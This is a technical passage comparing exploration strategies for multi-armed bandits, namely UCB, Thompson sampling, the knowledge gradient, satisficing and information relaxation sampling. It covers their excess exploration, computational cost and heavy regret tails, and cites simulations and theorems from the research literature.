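The knowledge gradient's main competitor was sometimes greedy choice. In the first model with cheaper tools, at g = 0.99, greedy choice averaged 8.129 per round and the knowledge gradient 8.126. The greedy agent usually had reason to carry all four tools, so it gathered information without seeking it. When the tools cost 3 each, carrying them all was less attractive, and the knowledge gradient did better, 6.01 to 5.76.

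UCB's threshold was tuned in advance for the best results. In the first model, the best threshold was at least 25%, the prior probability of the most likely hypothesis. No hypothesis counted as plausible at the start, so the best-performing version of UCB began by falling back on Thompson sampling instead of acting optimistically.

Francetich and Kreps limit their conclusions to these test problems, in which the agent's prior was correct by construction. They also show how the knowledge gradient can get stuck. Suppose one tool is always worth 5, another is worth 10 or 1, each costs 1, and the agent is 99% sure the second tool is usually worth 1. A single result of 10 would lower its confidence only to 92%, and it would still prefer the first tool. Two results of 10 in a row would change its decision, but the one-step calculation includes only the next result, so it gives trying the second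 tool no informational value, however patient the agent is.

### Information that optimism never buys

An agent can explore a great deal and still miss the cheapest way to learn. Francetich and Kreps consider adding a fifth tool to the independent model. This tool is never worth using for its own sake, but it costs very little, and its value each day reveals exactly how useful the other four tools were. Diagnostic tests play a similar role in medicine, since they provide information but don't cure anyone.

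UCB and Thompson sampling never select this tool, because they choose only among options that would be best if some hypothesis were true, and a useless tool is not part of the best set under any hypothesis. The repaired rule has the same restriction. The knowledge gradient would probably include the tool if it cost little enough and some result could change the agent's next choice. The agent would then earn nearly as much as one that observed all four tools every day for free.

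Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, prove that this weakness can be arbitrarily costly in linear bandits, where each arm's mean payoff is a known weighted sum of unknown quantities. One of their examples has two unknown quantities, whose true values are 1 and 0, and three arms. The first arm's mean payoff is the first quantity and the second arm's is the second quantity. The third arm's is a mixture that is almost identical to the first arm. With one choice of weights,

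third arm = 0.99 × (first quantity) + 0.02 × (second quantity).

The arms therefore have average rewards of 1, 0 and 0.99. To be sure that the first arm beats the third, the agent must know that the second quantity is less than half the first. The second arm measures that quantity directly, at a loss of 1 per trial. The third arm loses only 0.01 per trial, but the second quantity affects its reward so little, compared with the random noise, that the agent needs a vast number of trials to estimate it.

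The best achievable regret here grows like 8 log n. Without the second arm, it grows like 200 log n. An optimistic agent stops using the second arm once it is confident that this arm can't be the best, even though it still needs the information the arm provides. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that no rule based on optimism or Thompson sampling achieves the best rate in general.

Their result applies in the limit of very long runs. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that always chose the third arm would lose only 100, so with these weights the difference matters only in much longer runs. They also acknowledge that both methods are close to optimal in the worst case over all problems. The example of the fifth tool is the more practical warning, because the agent there would benefit from the information on the first day.

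### When optimism is a good rule

The first advantage of optimism is that the designer needs to know little in advance. UCB1 needs only a range for the payoffs, not a prior, a discount factor or a planned number of rounds. Its regret bound holds after any number of rounds, so it still applies if a deployment ends early or runs longer than expected.

Auer and colleagues found that this matters in practice when they simulated seven sets of arms for 100,000 rounds each and averaged the results over 100 runs. A rule that chose a random arm with gradually decreasing probability usually did best if they tuned it to the problem, but its performance dropped quickly if they tuned it badly. An optimistic rule called UCB1-Tuned, which adjusts its bonus to the observed variability of each arm, usually came close without tuning. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly every experiment with a bonus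 at most about a third as large, which suggests that UCB1 was exploring too much. However, Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for the smaller bonus.

Optimism is also easy to compute when the arms are separate, since the agent needs only an average and a count for each. In Francetich and Kreps's independent model, 10,000 of the longest runs took more than 48 hours with the knowledge gradient included and about 7 hours without it. Optimism has a smaller computational advantage over index rules. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a formula that closely approximates an index for normally distributed payoffs, using only the arm's posterior mean and variance and the number of rounds left. An agent that knows its horizon can therefore take the horizon into account with little computation.

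In more complicated problems, optimism can be hard to compute or far too strong. Osband and Van Roy study agents whose actions also change the situation they face next. An optimistic agent should find the best plan in the most favourable plausible world, but searching all plausible worlds can be intractable, so a common shortcut is to be optimistic about each quantity separately. Suppose a plan's value is the average of 100 independently estimated quantities, and the agent raises each estimate by two standard errors. The average rises by the same amount, but its standard error is only a tenth as large, so the agent acts on a value 20 of the average's standard errors above the original estimate. It will keep trying plans that, given the data, are very unlikely to be the best. Osband and Van Roy found this kind of excess in simulations of a standard optimistic method, while the estimates from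 posterior sampling stayed stable. Russo and Van Roy also stress that an optimistic rule's performance depends critically on how its designer constructs the confidence sets.

Optimism can also make it easier to draw statistical conclusions from the data an agent collects. *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) proves that adding optimism to Thompson sampling keeps the number of times the agent tries each worse arm within predictable limits, with a probability that approaches one as the run gets longer.

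The strongest theoretical defence of optimism is Russo's result that, for normally distributed payoffs, the Gittins index approaches an upper confidence bound (UCB) as the agent becomes more patient. Russo warns that UCB can still explore wastefully if payoffs are noisy relative to the time available because, unlike the Gittins index, it does not account for the noise.

The approach to this limit is slow. Russo's proof uses an agent that learns an arm's true mean from a single trial, so the agent's index is at least as high as the real one. For an arm with a posterior mean of zero, the table compares this agent's index with the matching upper confidence bound, the g-quantile of the posterior. Both are in posterior standard deviations above the mean.

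| Discount factor | Highest possible Gittins index | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 1.72 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 2.44 | 3.09 |

Even at g = 0.999, the upper confidence bound for an uncertain arm is higher than the value an optimal agent would assign to it. The result also assumes that the agent can abandon a bad arm and carry on as before, so it does not justify optimism where a trial can do lasting damage.

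## Why does Thompson sampling keep trying new options?

Thompson sampling chooses each option with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. Researchers call this probability matching. Unlike the Bayesian version of UCB, it never rules out an option as too implausible. The probability of choosing an option does not depend on how bad that option would be if it were not the best.

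In the example of the unknown option that pays H with probability p and L otherwise, the agent draws the good world with probability p and tries the option. If it draws the bad world, it takes the safe option, learns nothing, and draws again from the same beliefs in the next round. The probability that it has tried the option within n rounds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.01, this probability is 63% after 100 rounds and 99% after 460. Neither L nor the discount factor g appears in the formula. Making L a thousand times worse doesn't change which option is best in either world, and the agent uses the draw only to find the best option.

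Random timing does affect what the trial is worth. If trying the option immediately has a net discounted value of V, then Thompson sampling gets, on average,

V × p/[1 − g(1 − p)].

At p = 0.01 and g = 0.99, the fraction is about one half, so the agent gets about half the expected value of trying the option immediately, whether that value is positive or negative. If a good discovery adds 1 per round and the possible loss is 1,000, V is −989 and Thompson sampling loses about 497 on average, while an optimal agent never tries the option.

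The problem gets worse with more unfamiliar options. Suppose there are a hundred independent options like this one, each with a 1% chance of being good. The agent takes the safe option only if all hundred draws are bad. At the start, this happens in 37% of rounds. On average, the agent will try about 63 bad options before it finds a good one or runs out. An optimal agent with g = 0.99 would try none of the hundred if the possible loss were more than 1.01.

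### An agent that never returns to a good arm

*Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) gives an example in which Thompson sampling explores forever. Each arm gives a fixed reward, so one trial reveals everything about that arm. The agent's prior for each reward is uniform between 0 and 1. With K arms, no rule has more than a t/K chance of finding the best one within t rounds.

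If the number of arms is unlimited, every draw contains some untested arm that pays more than anything the agent has seen. Thompson sampling therefore tries a new arm in every round and never repeats one, even if it has just found an arm that pays 0.999. Its average payoff is 0.5 when the best possible is 1, so its expected discounted regret is

½ + ½g + ½g² + … = 1/[2(1 − g)].

UCB1 does no better, since it has to try every arm once before it can return to any of them.

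Now suppose that the agent settles for the first arm that pays at least 1 − ε. It needs about 1/ε trials on average, however many arms there are. Russo and Van Roy show that its regret is at most

1/(2ε) + ε/[2(1 − g)].

The first term covers the search, and the second covers how far the chosen arm falls short of 1. Reducing the tolerance ε lengthens the search but shrinks the shortfall. The sum is smallest at ε = √(1 − g), where it equals 1/√(1 − g).

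For comparison, the Bayes-optimal policy always plays the arm with the highest Gittins index. A tested arm's index is its known payoff, and solving for the point of indifference gives every untested arm an index of 1/[1 + √(1 − g)]. At g = 0.99 this is 0.909, so the Bayes-optimal policy also stops trying new arms once it finds one that pays at least 0.909.

| Discount factor | Regret of Thompson sampling | Upper limit on regret from settling | Regret of the Bayes-optimal policy |
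|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.9999 | 5,000 | 100 | 99 |

In this example, Thompson sampling explores excessively in the strict sense, and the excess grows with the agent's patience. An unlimited supply of arms is unrealistic, but the same thing happens whenever there are many more arms than rounds. Russo and Van Roy also simulated 5,000 problems, each with 250 arms and 500 rounds. With a tolerance of 0.05, the settling agent's regret per round fell much faster than Thompson sampling's in the early rounds, with both fixed and noisy payoffs.

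### Aiming for an option that is good enough

When payoffs are noisy, the agent can't be sure that an arm is within its tolerance. Russo and Van Roy's satisficing Thompson sampling lets it settle despite this uncertainty. (The economist Herbert Simon used "satisfice" for accepting a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best.) The designer defines a target arm that is nearly optimal but easier to identify than the best one. The agent then chooses each arm with the probability that it is the target.

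When there are many separate arms, the target can be the first arm whose mean payoff is within a set tolerance of the best possible. In each round, the agent draws a plausible mean for every arm it has already tried. Among the arms whose draws are within the tolerance, it plays the one it tried earliest. If no draw is that close, it tries a new arm. When the tolerance is zero, this is ordinary Thompson sampling.

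Russo and Van Roy prove a bound that splits the regret into two parts:

discounted regret ≤ D/(1 − g) + √[G × I/(1 − g²)].

D is how much less reward the target yields per round, on average, than the best option. The second term limits what the agent loses while it learns which option is the target. I is the mutual information between the target and the true world, which measures how much the agent must find out about the world to identify the target. G measures how much the agent loses to gain that information. It is a discounted average of a ratio calculated for each round, which is the square of the expected loss relative to the target, divided by the information gained about the target.

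An agent can need much less information if it settles for an arm slightly worse than the best. Identifying the best of a thousand equally promising arms takes about 10 bits of information, and identifying the best of a million takes about 20. In the example with fixed payoffs, identifying the first arm whose payoff is within 0.1 of the best takes 4.7 bits, even if the number of arms is unlimited.

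Russo and Van Roy use rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, to work out how much less an agent can learn if it accepts a given shortfall in reward. Lossy compression shrinks a photograph by omitting detail that viewers will hardly notice, and the theory gives the smallest file size that keeps the average error below a chosen level. For a learning agent, the unknown world takes the place of the photograph and lost reward takes the place of error, so the theory gives the least information about the world that the agent needs for its average reward to be within D of the best.

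The analogy is incomplete because every bit of a file is equally easy to send, whereas some facts may be much harder to learn than others. The target that needs the least information may not be the easiest to learn, which is why the bound also contains G.

Satisficing also works when options share features. In another of the paper's simulations, an agent had 50 rounds to choose among 400 advertisements. Each advertisement's revenue depended on two yes-or-no features and on an effect unique to that advertisement. Among agents that used the features, satisficing Thompson sampling earned an average of 1.21 per round and ordinary Thompson sampling earned 0.67. A satisficing agent that ignored the features still earned 0.79.

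Satisficing stops the search for small improvements, but a tolerance does not protect against a terrible option. With the unknown option that pays H or L, the safe option is always an acceptable target if H exceeds s by no more than the tolerance, so the agent never experiments. If H exceeds s by more than that, the agent tries the unknown option with probability p, as under ordinary Thompson sampling, even if the possible loss is much larger than the possible gain.

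### Drawing a future as well as a world

Thompson sampling chooses as if it were about to learn the true payoff of every arm. An agent with ten rounds left will see at most ten more results, so it has less use for exploration. *Thompson Sampling with Information Relaxation Penalties* (Min, Maglaras and Moallemi, 2018; journal version, Min et al., 2025) presents a family of rules that take the number of remaining rounds into account.

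The simplest rule, IRS.FH, changes Thompson sampling only slightly. After drawing a possible world, the agent simulates the results it would see from each arm if it tried that arm in all but one of the remaining rounds. It then uses these simulated results to update its estimate of each arm and chooses the arm with the highest estimate. In the last round there is nothing to simulate, so the agent takes the arm with the highest posterior mean, which is optimal.

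Thompson sampling has an 11% chance of giving the tenth patient treatment B. IRS.FH lowers this to 7.4% with ten patients left, 1.8% with three left, and zero with two left. The optimal choice in all these cases is A, so IRS.FH improves on Thompson sampling but still explores too much.

The general method, information relaxation sampling, lets the agent plan with knowledge of a simulated future but charges it for using that knowledge. In each round, the agent does the following:

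1. It draws a world from the posterior and simulates the result of every future trial of every arm.
2. It finds the sequence of choices that would earn the most in that future, after penalties.
3. It makes the first of those choices, sees the real result, updates its beliefs and starts again.

The penalties must average zero for any policy that makes no use of the simulated future. Thompson sampling is a special case in which the penalty removes only the benefit of knowing which individual trials will be lucky, so the agent can still benefit from knowing each arm's true mean. An ideal penalty removes all the benefit of foresight, which makes the resulting policy Bayes-optimal. Computing the ideal penalty requires solving the original problem, so Min and colleagues use approximations.

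The unknown option with two payoffs shows how a stricter penalty changes the decision. Suppose a good discovery adds 1 per round, p is 0.1 and 100 rounds remain. The optimal agent will risk a loss of up to 11.1. Thompson sampling sets no limit on this loss, and neither does IRS.FH until the last round.

A stricter rule, IRS.V-Zero, values each trial at the payoff the agent would expect from the results it had seen by then. The first trial therefore counts at the option's average payoff, which includes L, so the agent will not risk a loss of more than about 110. That limit is still ten times too high, because an agent that has drawn the good world counts on the full gain in the 99 later rounds, although it gives that world only a 10% chance.

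IRS.V-EMax also charges for knowing how the agent's beliefs will change. In this example it gives exactly the optimal limit of 11.1, and the agent makes a worthwhile trial at once. (Like the knowledge gradient, it is exact here only because one trial reveals everything.)

Min and colleagues compared the rules in 20,000 simulated runs of each problem. The first two problems in the table have 0-or-1 payoffs and uniform priors. In the third, payoffs are normally distributed and some arms are much noisier than others. IRS.Index scores each arm by comparing it with a safe option in a simulated future, much as the finite-horizon Gittins index does.

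| Rule | Regret, 2 arms, 200 rounds | Regret, 10 arms, 500 rounds | Regret, 5 arms with unequal noise, 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.45 | 23.59 | 121.99 |
| IRS.FH | 3.17 | 22.08 | 103.03 |
| IRS.V-Zero | 2.87 | 19.54 | 89.59 |
| IRS.V-EMax | 2.70 | too slow to run | not reported |
| IRS.Index | 2.29 | 13.62 | 100.20 |
| Bayesian UCB | 2.72 | 17.77 | 220.66 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 2.24 | too slow to compute | not reported |

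Thompson sampling explores too much, which matters little in a small problem but more when there are many arms. With two arms, its regret is about 50% higher than the optimal policy's, but this amounts to only 1.2 fewer successes over 200 rounds, when the optimal policy gets about 131. With ten arms, Thompson sampling gets ten fewer successes than IRS.Index over 500 rounds.

In the third problem, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the most predictable arm and 10 for the least predictable. Estimating an arm's mean to within about 0.1 takes one trial for the most predictable arm and 10,000 for the least. Thompson sampling keeps returning to the least predictable arm because its mean might be high, although 500 rounds are too few to find out precisely. UCB has the same fault and did far worse than Thompson sampling. A variant of IRS.Index had the lowest regret, at 72.43.

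The better rules need much more computation. A 200-round run with two arms took 17 milliseconds with Thompson sampling, 37 milliseconds with IRS.FH and nearly 30 seconds with IRS.V-EMax. IRS.FH therefore needs little computation to address what Min and colleagues call a common practical criticism of Thompson sampling, that it explores too much. *Improving Thompson Sampling via Information Relaxation for Budgeted Multi-armed Bandits* (Jeong and Min, 2024) extends the method to arms that use up different amounts of a limited resource.

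The simulated futures also help a designer judge how much improvement is still possible. The average penalized total is an upper limit on what any policy can earn, and a stricter penalty brings that limit closer to the most that a policy can actually earn. In the problem with unequal noise, the best rule tested earned 88% of what an agent that knew every mean from the start would earn. It earned 94% of the tighter limit from IRS.V-Zero, so at least half of the apparent room for improvement was out of reach for any policy.

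### What Thompson sampling optimizes

Thompson proposed the rule as a heuristic and did not derive it from an objective. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* shows that, with two arms, the rule nevertheless solves a small optimization problem in every round. Let M be the payoff that the agent would expect if it could learn which arm was better before choosing, and let x be the expected payoff of its actual choice, which may be random. Thompson sampling picks the x that minimizes

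(M − x)² + νx.

The first term favours a high immediate payoff. The second penalizes greedy choices, with strength ν. For Thompson sampling, ν is the covariance between the gap in the two arms' payoffs and the sign of that gap. ν is large when the agent is unsure which arm is better and a wrong choice would greatly reduce the payoff.

For the tenth patient, M is 0.715 and ν is 0.11. The minimum is at x = M − ν/2 = 0.66, which is the expected cure rate when the agent gives A with probability 89% and B with probability 11%. A greedy choice would have an expected cure rate of 0.70.

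This form also shows why the size of a possible loss does not affect the agent's behavior. A worse L counts more heavily against trying the unknown option, but it also raises ν, which increases the penalty on greed. The two effects cancel exactly, so the probability of trying the option stays at p.

The paper compares Thompson sampling with a policy that minimizes total squared regret. This total, S, is the sum over an unlimited future of the squares of the regret the agent expects in each round, given its beliefs at the time. Ordinary regret over T rounds is at most √(S × T), so minimizing S gives the best guarantee of this form. In each round, the minimizing policy solves the same problem as Thompson sampling but with a different ν. It sets ν by comparing how much each arm would reduce future squared regret with how much immediate payoff the agent would give up. If one arm offers both the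 higher expected payoff and the more useful information, ν is zero and the agent chooses that arm.

Thompson sampling doesn't adjust for such cases. In one of the paper's examples, the first arm's mean payoff has a posterior mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, while the second arm's has a posterior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first arm is better on average, and the agent has much more to learn about it. Yet Thompson sampling chooses the second arm 42% of the time, because that is the probability that the second arm is better. Each such choice loses 2 on average and isn't really exploration, since the agent already knows the second arm's mean payoff well and learns almost nothing by choosing it.

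When one arm is fully known, the comparison policy has a simple formula. If the unknown arm looks worse on average, the agent tries it with probability

(expected gain per round from knowing which arm is better) / (expected loss from one trial),

or with certainty if the ratio is above 1. For the option that pays H or L, with p = 0.1 and H − s = 1, the probability is about 1% if the possible loss is 11.1 and about 0.01% if it is 1,000. Thompson sampling tries the option with probability 10% in both cases.

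In simulations with two arms, 0-or-1 payoffs and uniform priors, an approximation to the comparison policy had 30% less regret than Thompson sampling after 20 rounds. A single change to Thompson sampling closed about 90% of this gap. In every round, the agent calculates the future squared regret that Thompson sampling would incur after each possible result, then makes the choice that would be best if Thompson sampling made all the later ones.

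Multiplying ν by a constant is a simpler correction, but it doesn't work reliably. The paper proves that for any constant other than 1, some prior makes the agent commit permanently to one arm even though the other may be better. A designer therefore can't safely make Thompson sampling more cautious by scaling ν down.

The comparison policy is not Bayes-optimal in the sense of maximizing expected reward. It has no discount factor or final round, so it will eventually try the option with a possible loss of 1,000, after about 9,000 rounds on average. The paper also acknowledges that minimizing squared regret does not necessarily minimize ordinary regret over any particular number of rounds.

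### The case for plain Thompson sampling

Despite these faults, Thompson sampling has strong guarantees over long runs. Min and colleagues cite a proof by Sébastien Bubeck and Che-Yu Liu that its Bayesian regret over T rounds with K arms is at most 14√(KT) when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. With two arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 19,800, or 0.02 per round. Over 200 rounds it is 280, which is more than the maximum possible loss of 200 and far above the simulated regret of 3.45. The bound also grows with the number of arms, so it doesn't limit regret in the example with unlimited arms. The proof also assumes that the agent's prior is correct.

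Thompson sampling is also simple, needing only one draw from the posterior per round and, like UCB1, no discount factor or planned number of rounds. Min and colleagues prove that the choice probabilities of IRS.FH and IRS.V-Zero converge to those of Thompson sampling as the number of remaining rounds grows. An agent therefore gains little from using either of them instead while many rounds remain.

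Russo and Van Roy say one reason Thompson sampling is widely used is that it copes well with delayed feedback. Suppose ten patients arrive before any of their results are known. A UCB rule that calculates its scores only from completed trials gives all ten treatment B, even though B failed in its only trial, at an expected loss of 3.7 recoveries compared with giving them A. Thompson sampling makes a new draw for each patient, so on average it gives B to only about one of the ten, at an expected loss of 0.4 recoveries, and still collects some evidence about B.

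## Can good average results hide rare large losses?

UCB and Thompson sampling both keep expected regret low over long runs, but an algorithm with low expected regret can still have a heavy regret tail. In *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, Fan and Glynn (2024) studied how often a single run goes badly wrong under the algorithms with the lowest average regret. They found that the worst runs come from exploring too little, which complicates the case against exploration.

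### A tail of roughly one over x

Fan and Glynn call an algorithm optimized if, in the long run, it tries each worse arm no more often than the minimum Lai and Robbins established. Thompson sampling is optimized in many settings, as is KL-UCB, a version of UCB that fits its confidence intervals to the type of payoff. For normal payoffs with a known variance σ², KL-UCB's bonus at round t for an arm tried N times is σ√(2 log t/N).

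Fan and Glynn prove that under any optimized algorithm, with normal payoffs and most other continuous ones,

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for large x, up to a constant fraction of the horizon T. Regret above 100 then has a probability of the order of 1 in 100, and regret above 1,000 a probability of the order of 1 in 1,000. The theorem says how the probability scales and leaves constant factors open, so the true figures could be several times higher or lower.

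This tail is about as heavy as it can be while the average stays good. Runs with regret above 1,000 are ten times rarer than runs with regret above 100, but they lose ten times as much, so each tenfold range of regret adds the same amount to the average. Up to T, these contributions add up in proportion to log T, which is how fast an optimized algorithm's expected regret grows. If the tail were any heavier, expected regret would grow as a power of T.

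A typical run doesn't show this. Suppose two arms have payoffs with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by 0.5, and the agent plays 10,000 rounds. Fan and Glynn quote formulas from their earlier work that give a regret of about 37 in a typical run, with a standard deviation of 17. If regret were normally distributed, a value above 1,000 would be 56 standard deviations above the mean and would practically never occur. Under the 1/x rule, it occurs in roughly one run in a thousand. Minimizing expected regret also does not control expected squared regret, which grows almost in proportion to T.

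### How the better arm drops out of use

Suppose the better arm has a mean of 0.5 and the worse arm a mean of 0, and the first two payoffs from the better arm average −3. KL-UCB then gives the better arm a score of −3 + √(log t). The worse arm's score stays at about 0 or slightly above, so the agent won't return to the better arm until log t is at least 9, which is after round 8,100. Unlike a greedy agent, this one eventually comes back, but the logarithm grows so slowly that most of the run may be over by then. Two payoffs this bad are very unlikely, but longer and milder runs of bad luck have the same effect, and their probabilities add up.

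To find out how likely such runs are, Fan and Glynn use a technique called a change of measure. They compare the real world with an imaginary one in which the "better" arm's mean is actually below the other arm's by some amount m. In the imaginary world, the agent is right to avoid that arm, and an optimized agent tries it only about 2σ² log T/m² times in T rounds. So for the real arm to pass as the imaginary one, its luck has to be bad for only that many trials. If Δ is the real gap between the arms, the two versions of the arm have means that differ by m + Δ, and each trial multiplies the probability of a successful imitation by about e^(−(m + Δ)²/2σ²). If the imitation succeeds, the agent sees the same payoffs in both worlds and makes the same choices. Multiplying over all the trials gives

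P(the agent uses the worse arm almost all the time) ≥ roughly T^(−(m + Δ)²/m²).

This holds for any m. The exponent is −4 when m equals Δ, −1.21 when m is 10Δ, and −1.02 when m is 100Δ. Increasing m therefore brings the exponent arbitrarily close to −1, whatever the true gap between the two arms.

Good luck for the worse arm is a much smaller danger. The agent keeps using an arm that looks good, so the luck would have to last for a number of rounds proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn confirm that in runs with large regret, the worse arm's average is almost always close to its true mean. Adding more arms doesn't change the tail much. The agent settles on the third-best arm only if both better arms are unlucky, which has a probability of about 1/x² or less.

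The tail is thinner for payoffs of 0 or 1, because no single result can look worse than a failure. With cure rates of 80% and 60%, KL-UCB's exponent is −log(0.2)/log(0.4), or −1.76, so the probability of regret above 1,000 is on the order of 1 in 190,000. With cure rates of 80% and 79%, the exponent is −1.03, so the tail is nearly as heavy as 1/x when the treatments are almost equally good. But the worse treatment then loses only 0.01 recoveries per patient, so regret can become large only over a very long run. Panda and Agrawal (2026) found in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* that the condition behind the exact 1/x result also fails for algorithms designed for every payoff distribution on a bounded range.

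Some rules, including standard UCB and Thompson sampling, have expected regret that grows only logarithmically in every fixed problem. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2022) shows that for any such rule, the worst-case probability of losing a fixed fraction of the horizon T falls no faster than some power of T.

### When payoffs vary more than the agent assumes

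An optimized algorithm has no margin for error, since any tail heavier than 1/x makes expected regret grow as a power of T. Fan and Glynn show that an underestimate of the noise is enough. If KL-UCB assumes a variance of σ² and the actual variance is σ₀², then

P(regret > x) ≈ x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

Noisier payoffs make an unlucky start more common, and the agent's bonus is too small to bring it back in time.

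| Actual variance ÷ assumed variance | Regret above 100 | Regret above 1,000 | Growth of expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | log T |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 32 | about T^0.5 |
| 4 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 6 | about T^0.75 |

The larger the error, the closer expected regret comes to growing in proportion to the horizon. Fan and Glynn checked the formula in simulations with a gap of 0.1 between the arms and actual variances from 1 to 4 times the assumed value, using two million runs for each. The probability that the agent spent at least 80% of the rounds on the worse arm scaled as predicted. The same formula holds for Thompson sampling when it assumes too little noise. (A wrong prior about the arms' means is a different problem.)

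In theory, even a slight underestimate of the variance makes expected regret grow as a power of the number of rounds, T, but small errors matter only in extremely long runs. If the variance is 10% higher than assumed, regret grows as T^0.09, which is only about 3.5 after a million rounds. Underestimating the variance by a factor of two or four is a practical concern.

An agent that gets the variance right can still fail if it wrongly assumes that successive payoffs from an arm are independent. Suppose that each payoff carries over a fraction β of the previous one's deviation from the mean. Fan and Glynn prove that the tail exponent is then at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β), and their simulations gave exponents close to this bound. At β = 0.5 the bound is −1/3, which corresponds to a 1 in 10 chance of regret above 1,000.

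They find a similar effect with successes and failures. Suppose the best arm succeeds 80% of the time and the second-best 70%. If results are independent, the exponent is −1.34. If the best arm instead succeeds 85% of the time after a success and 60% of the time after a failure, its overall success rate is unchanged, but the exponent rises to −0.76. This happens because failures come in clusters, and the agent overestimates how much evidence each cluster provides.

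### Paying for a thinner tail

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more. They multiply the log t in KL-UCB's formula by 1 + b, which for normal payoffs makes the bonus √(1 + b) times as large. The tail then falls at least as fast as

x^(−(1 + b)),

and long-run expected regret is 1 + b times as high. The table shows the scaling for normal payoffs, again ignoring constant factors. It applies only when x is well above the regret of a typical run.

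| Exploration (1 + b) | Regret above 100 | Regret above 1,000 | Regret above 1,000 if the variance is twice as high as assumed | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 180 | × 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | × 2 |

Fan and Glynn tested values of b from 0 to 0.75, with 40 million runs of 7,000 rounds for each value, and the exponents matched the predictions. They also prove that any algorithm that makes large regret rarer in every problem of a given class must try the worse arms more often on average.

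Whether doubling exploration is worthwhile depends on how much worse a large loss is than many small ones. In the example with a gap of 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, doubling exploration adds about 37 to average regret. If the 1/x rule held exactly, all the runs with regret above 1,000 would together contribute only about 3 to the average. A designer who cares only about the average should therefore not double exploration. A hospital that gets only one run might choose to double it if losing 1,000 recoveries would be a scandal. The case for doubling is also stronger if the designer is unsure about the noise, because doubling keeps expected regret logarithmic for variances up to nearly twice the assumed value.

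Some of UCB1's apparently wasteful exploration protects against rare large losses. Its bonus would be the optimized one for normal payoffs with a variance of 1. But payoffs between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4, so UCB1 explores as though 1 + b were 4. By Fan and Glynn's result, its regret tail falls at least as fast as 1/x⁴. UCB1-Tuned did better on average in Auer and colleagues' simulations with a bonus at most about a third as large. That corresponds to a 1 + b of about one half, which is too low for the guarantee to apply. Averages over 100 runs would hardly ever show the rare losses that UCB1's larger bonus protects against.

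### A bonus that protects against a bad start

Simchi-Levi and colleagues change the shape of the bonus instead of multiplying it by a constant. For an arm with n trials, they compare

standard bonus: σ√(η log T/n)

new bonus: σ√(ηT log T)/n,

where η is a tuning parameter and T is the planned number of rounds. The new bonus is larger by a factor of √(T/n), so it starts out much larger and shrinks faster.

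The new rule amounts to giving every arm a head start. An arm's score is its average payoff plus the bonus, which equals

(total payoff so far + σ√(ηT log T))/n.

With σ = 1, η = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the head start is 303. Two payoffs that average −3 use up only 6 of it, so they no longer make the agent abandon the arm. The agent neglects the better arm only if that arm's total payoff falls short by more than the head start. A few trials can't produce such a shortfall, and over very many trials luck averages out. Failure is most likely in between, at roughly the order of √T trials, and its probability falls exponentially in √T.

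Simchi-Levi and colleagues prove that, whatever the arms' means, the probability that regret exceeds any fixed fraction of the horizon T is at most e^(−C√T) for some constant C. Worst-case expected regret grows no faster than √(T log T), about the same rate as for standard UCB. No rule that keeps worst-case expected regret close to √T can make the probability of such large losses fall substantially faster. The guarantee also holds if the agent underestimates the noise level σ, which has the same effect as using a smaller η. This reduces C but leaves the √T in the exponent unchanged.

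The drawback is higher average regret on easy problems. The worse arm gets the same head start, and the agent keeps returning to it until the head start is used up, which adds about 300 to regret whether the gap is large or small. When the gap is 0.5, an optimized algorithm loses about 37 on average. Setting η to 0.01 cuts the head start to 30, but the head start grows like √T while the optimized algorithm's regret grows like log T. After a million rounds, regret is about 370, compared with 55 for the optimized algorithm. With two arms, σ = 1 and η = 4, the formal bound on expected regret over 10,000 rounds is about 4,900, close to the 5,000 the agent would lose by always using the worse arm when the gap is 0.5.

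*A Simple and Optimal Policy Design for Online Learning*, the conference version by Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, reports the simulations. Two arms had means of 0.2 and 0.8 and a noise standard deviation of 1, and each rule ran 5,000 times for 500 rounds. Always playing the better arm would earn about 400, and always playing the worse one about 100. A substantial share of runs under the standard rules, including Thompson sampling, ended near 100, especially with small bonuses, while almost none did under the new rule. The new UCB rule combined a high average with a thin tail at the smallest of four settings, σ√η = 0.1. Its bonus at that setting is 5.6 after one trial, 0.56 after ten and 0.06 after a hundred. The largest standard bonus tested was 2.0, 0.63 and 0.20 at the same points, so the new rule explored more at the start and less later.

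However, the comparison favors the new rule. KL-UCB would set σ√η to 1.41 for this noise, but the largest value tested was 0.8. The tested version of Thompson sampling also assumed less noise than there was. The results show that standard rules fail badly when they explore too little, and that the new rule is robust to the same mistake. The test didn't compare the new rule with a standard rule that has the right bonus.

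Knowing the length of the run, T, in advance also helps, because the agent can plan its early exploration for the full length. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*, consider rules whose expected regret in any given problem grows no faster than about T^β. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the smallest achievable probability of regret above x is e^(−T^β) if the agent knows T, and e^(−x^β) if it doesn't. With β = ½, T = 10,000 and x = 1,000, the exponents are −100 and about −32.

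### Forcing the agent to keep checking

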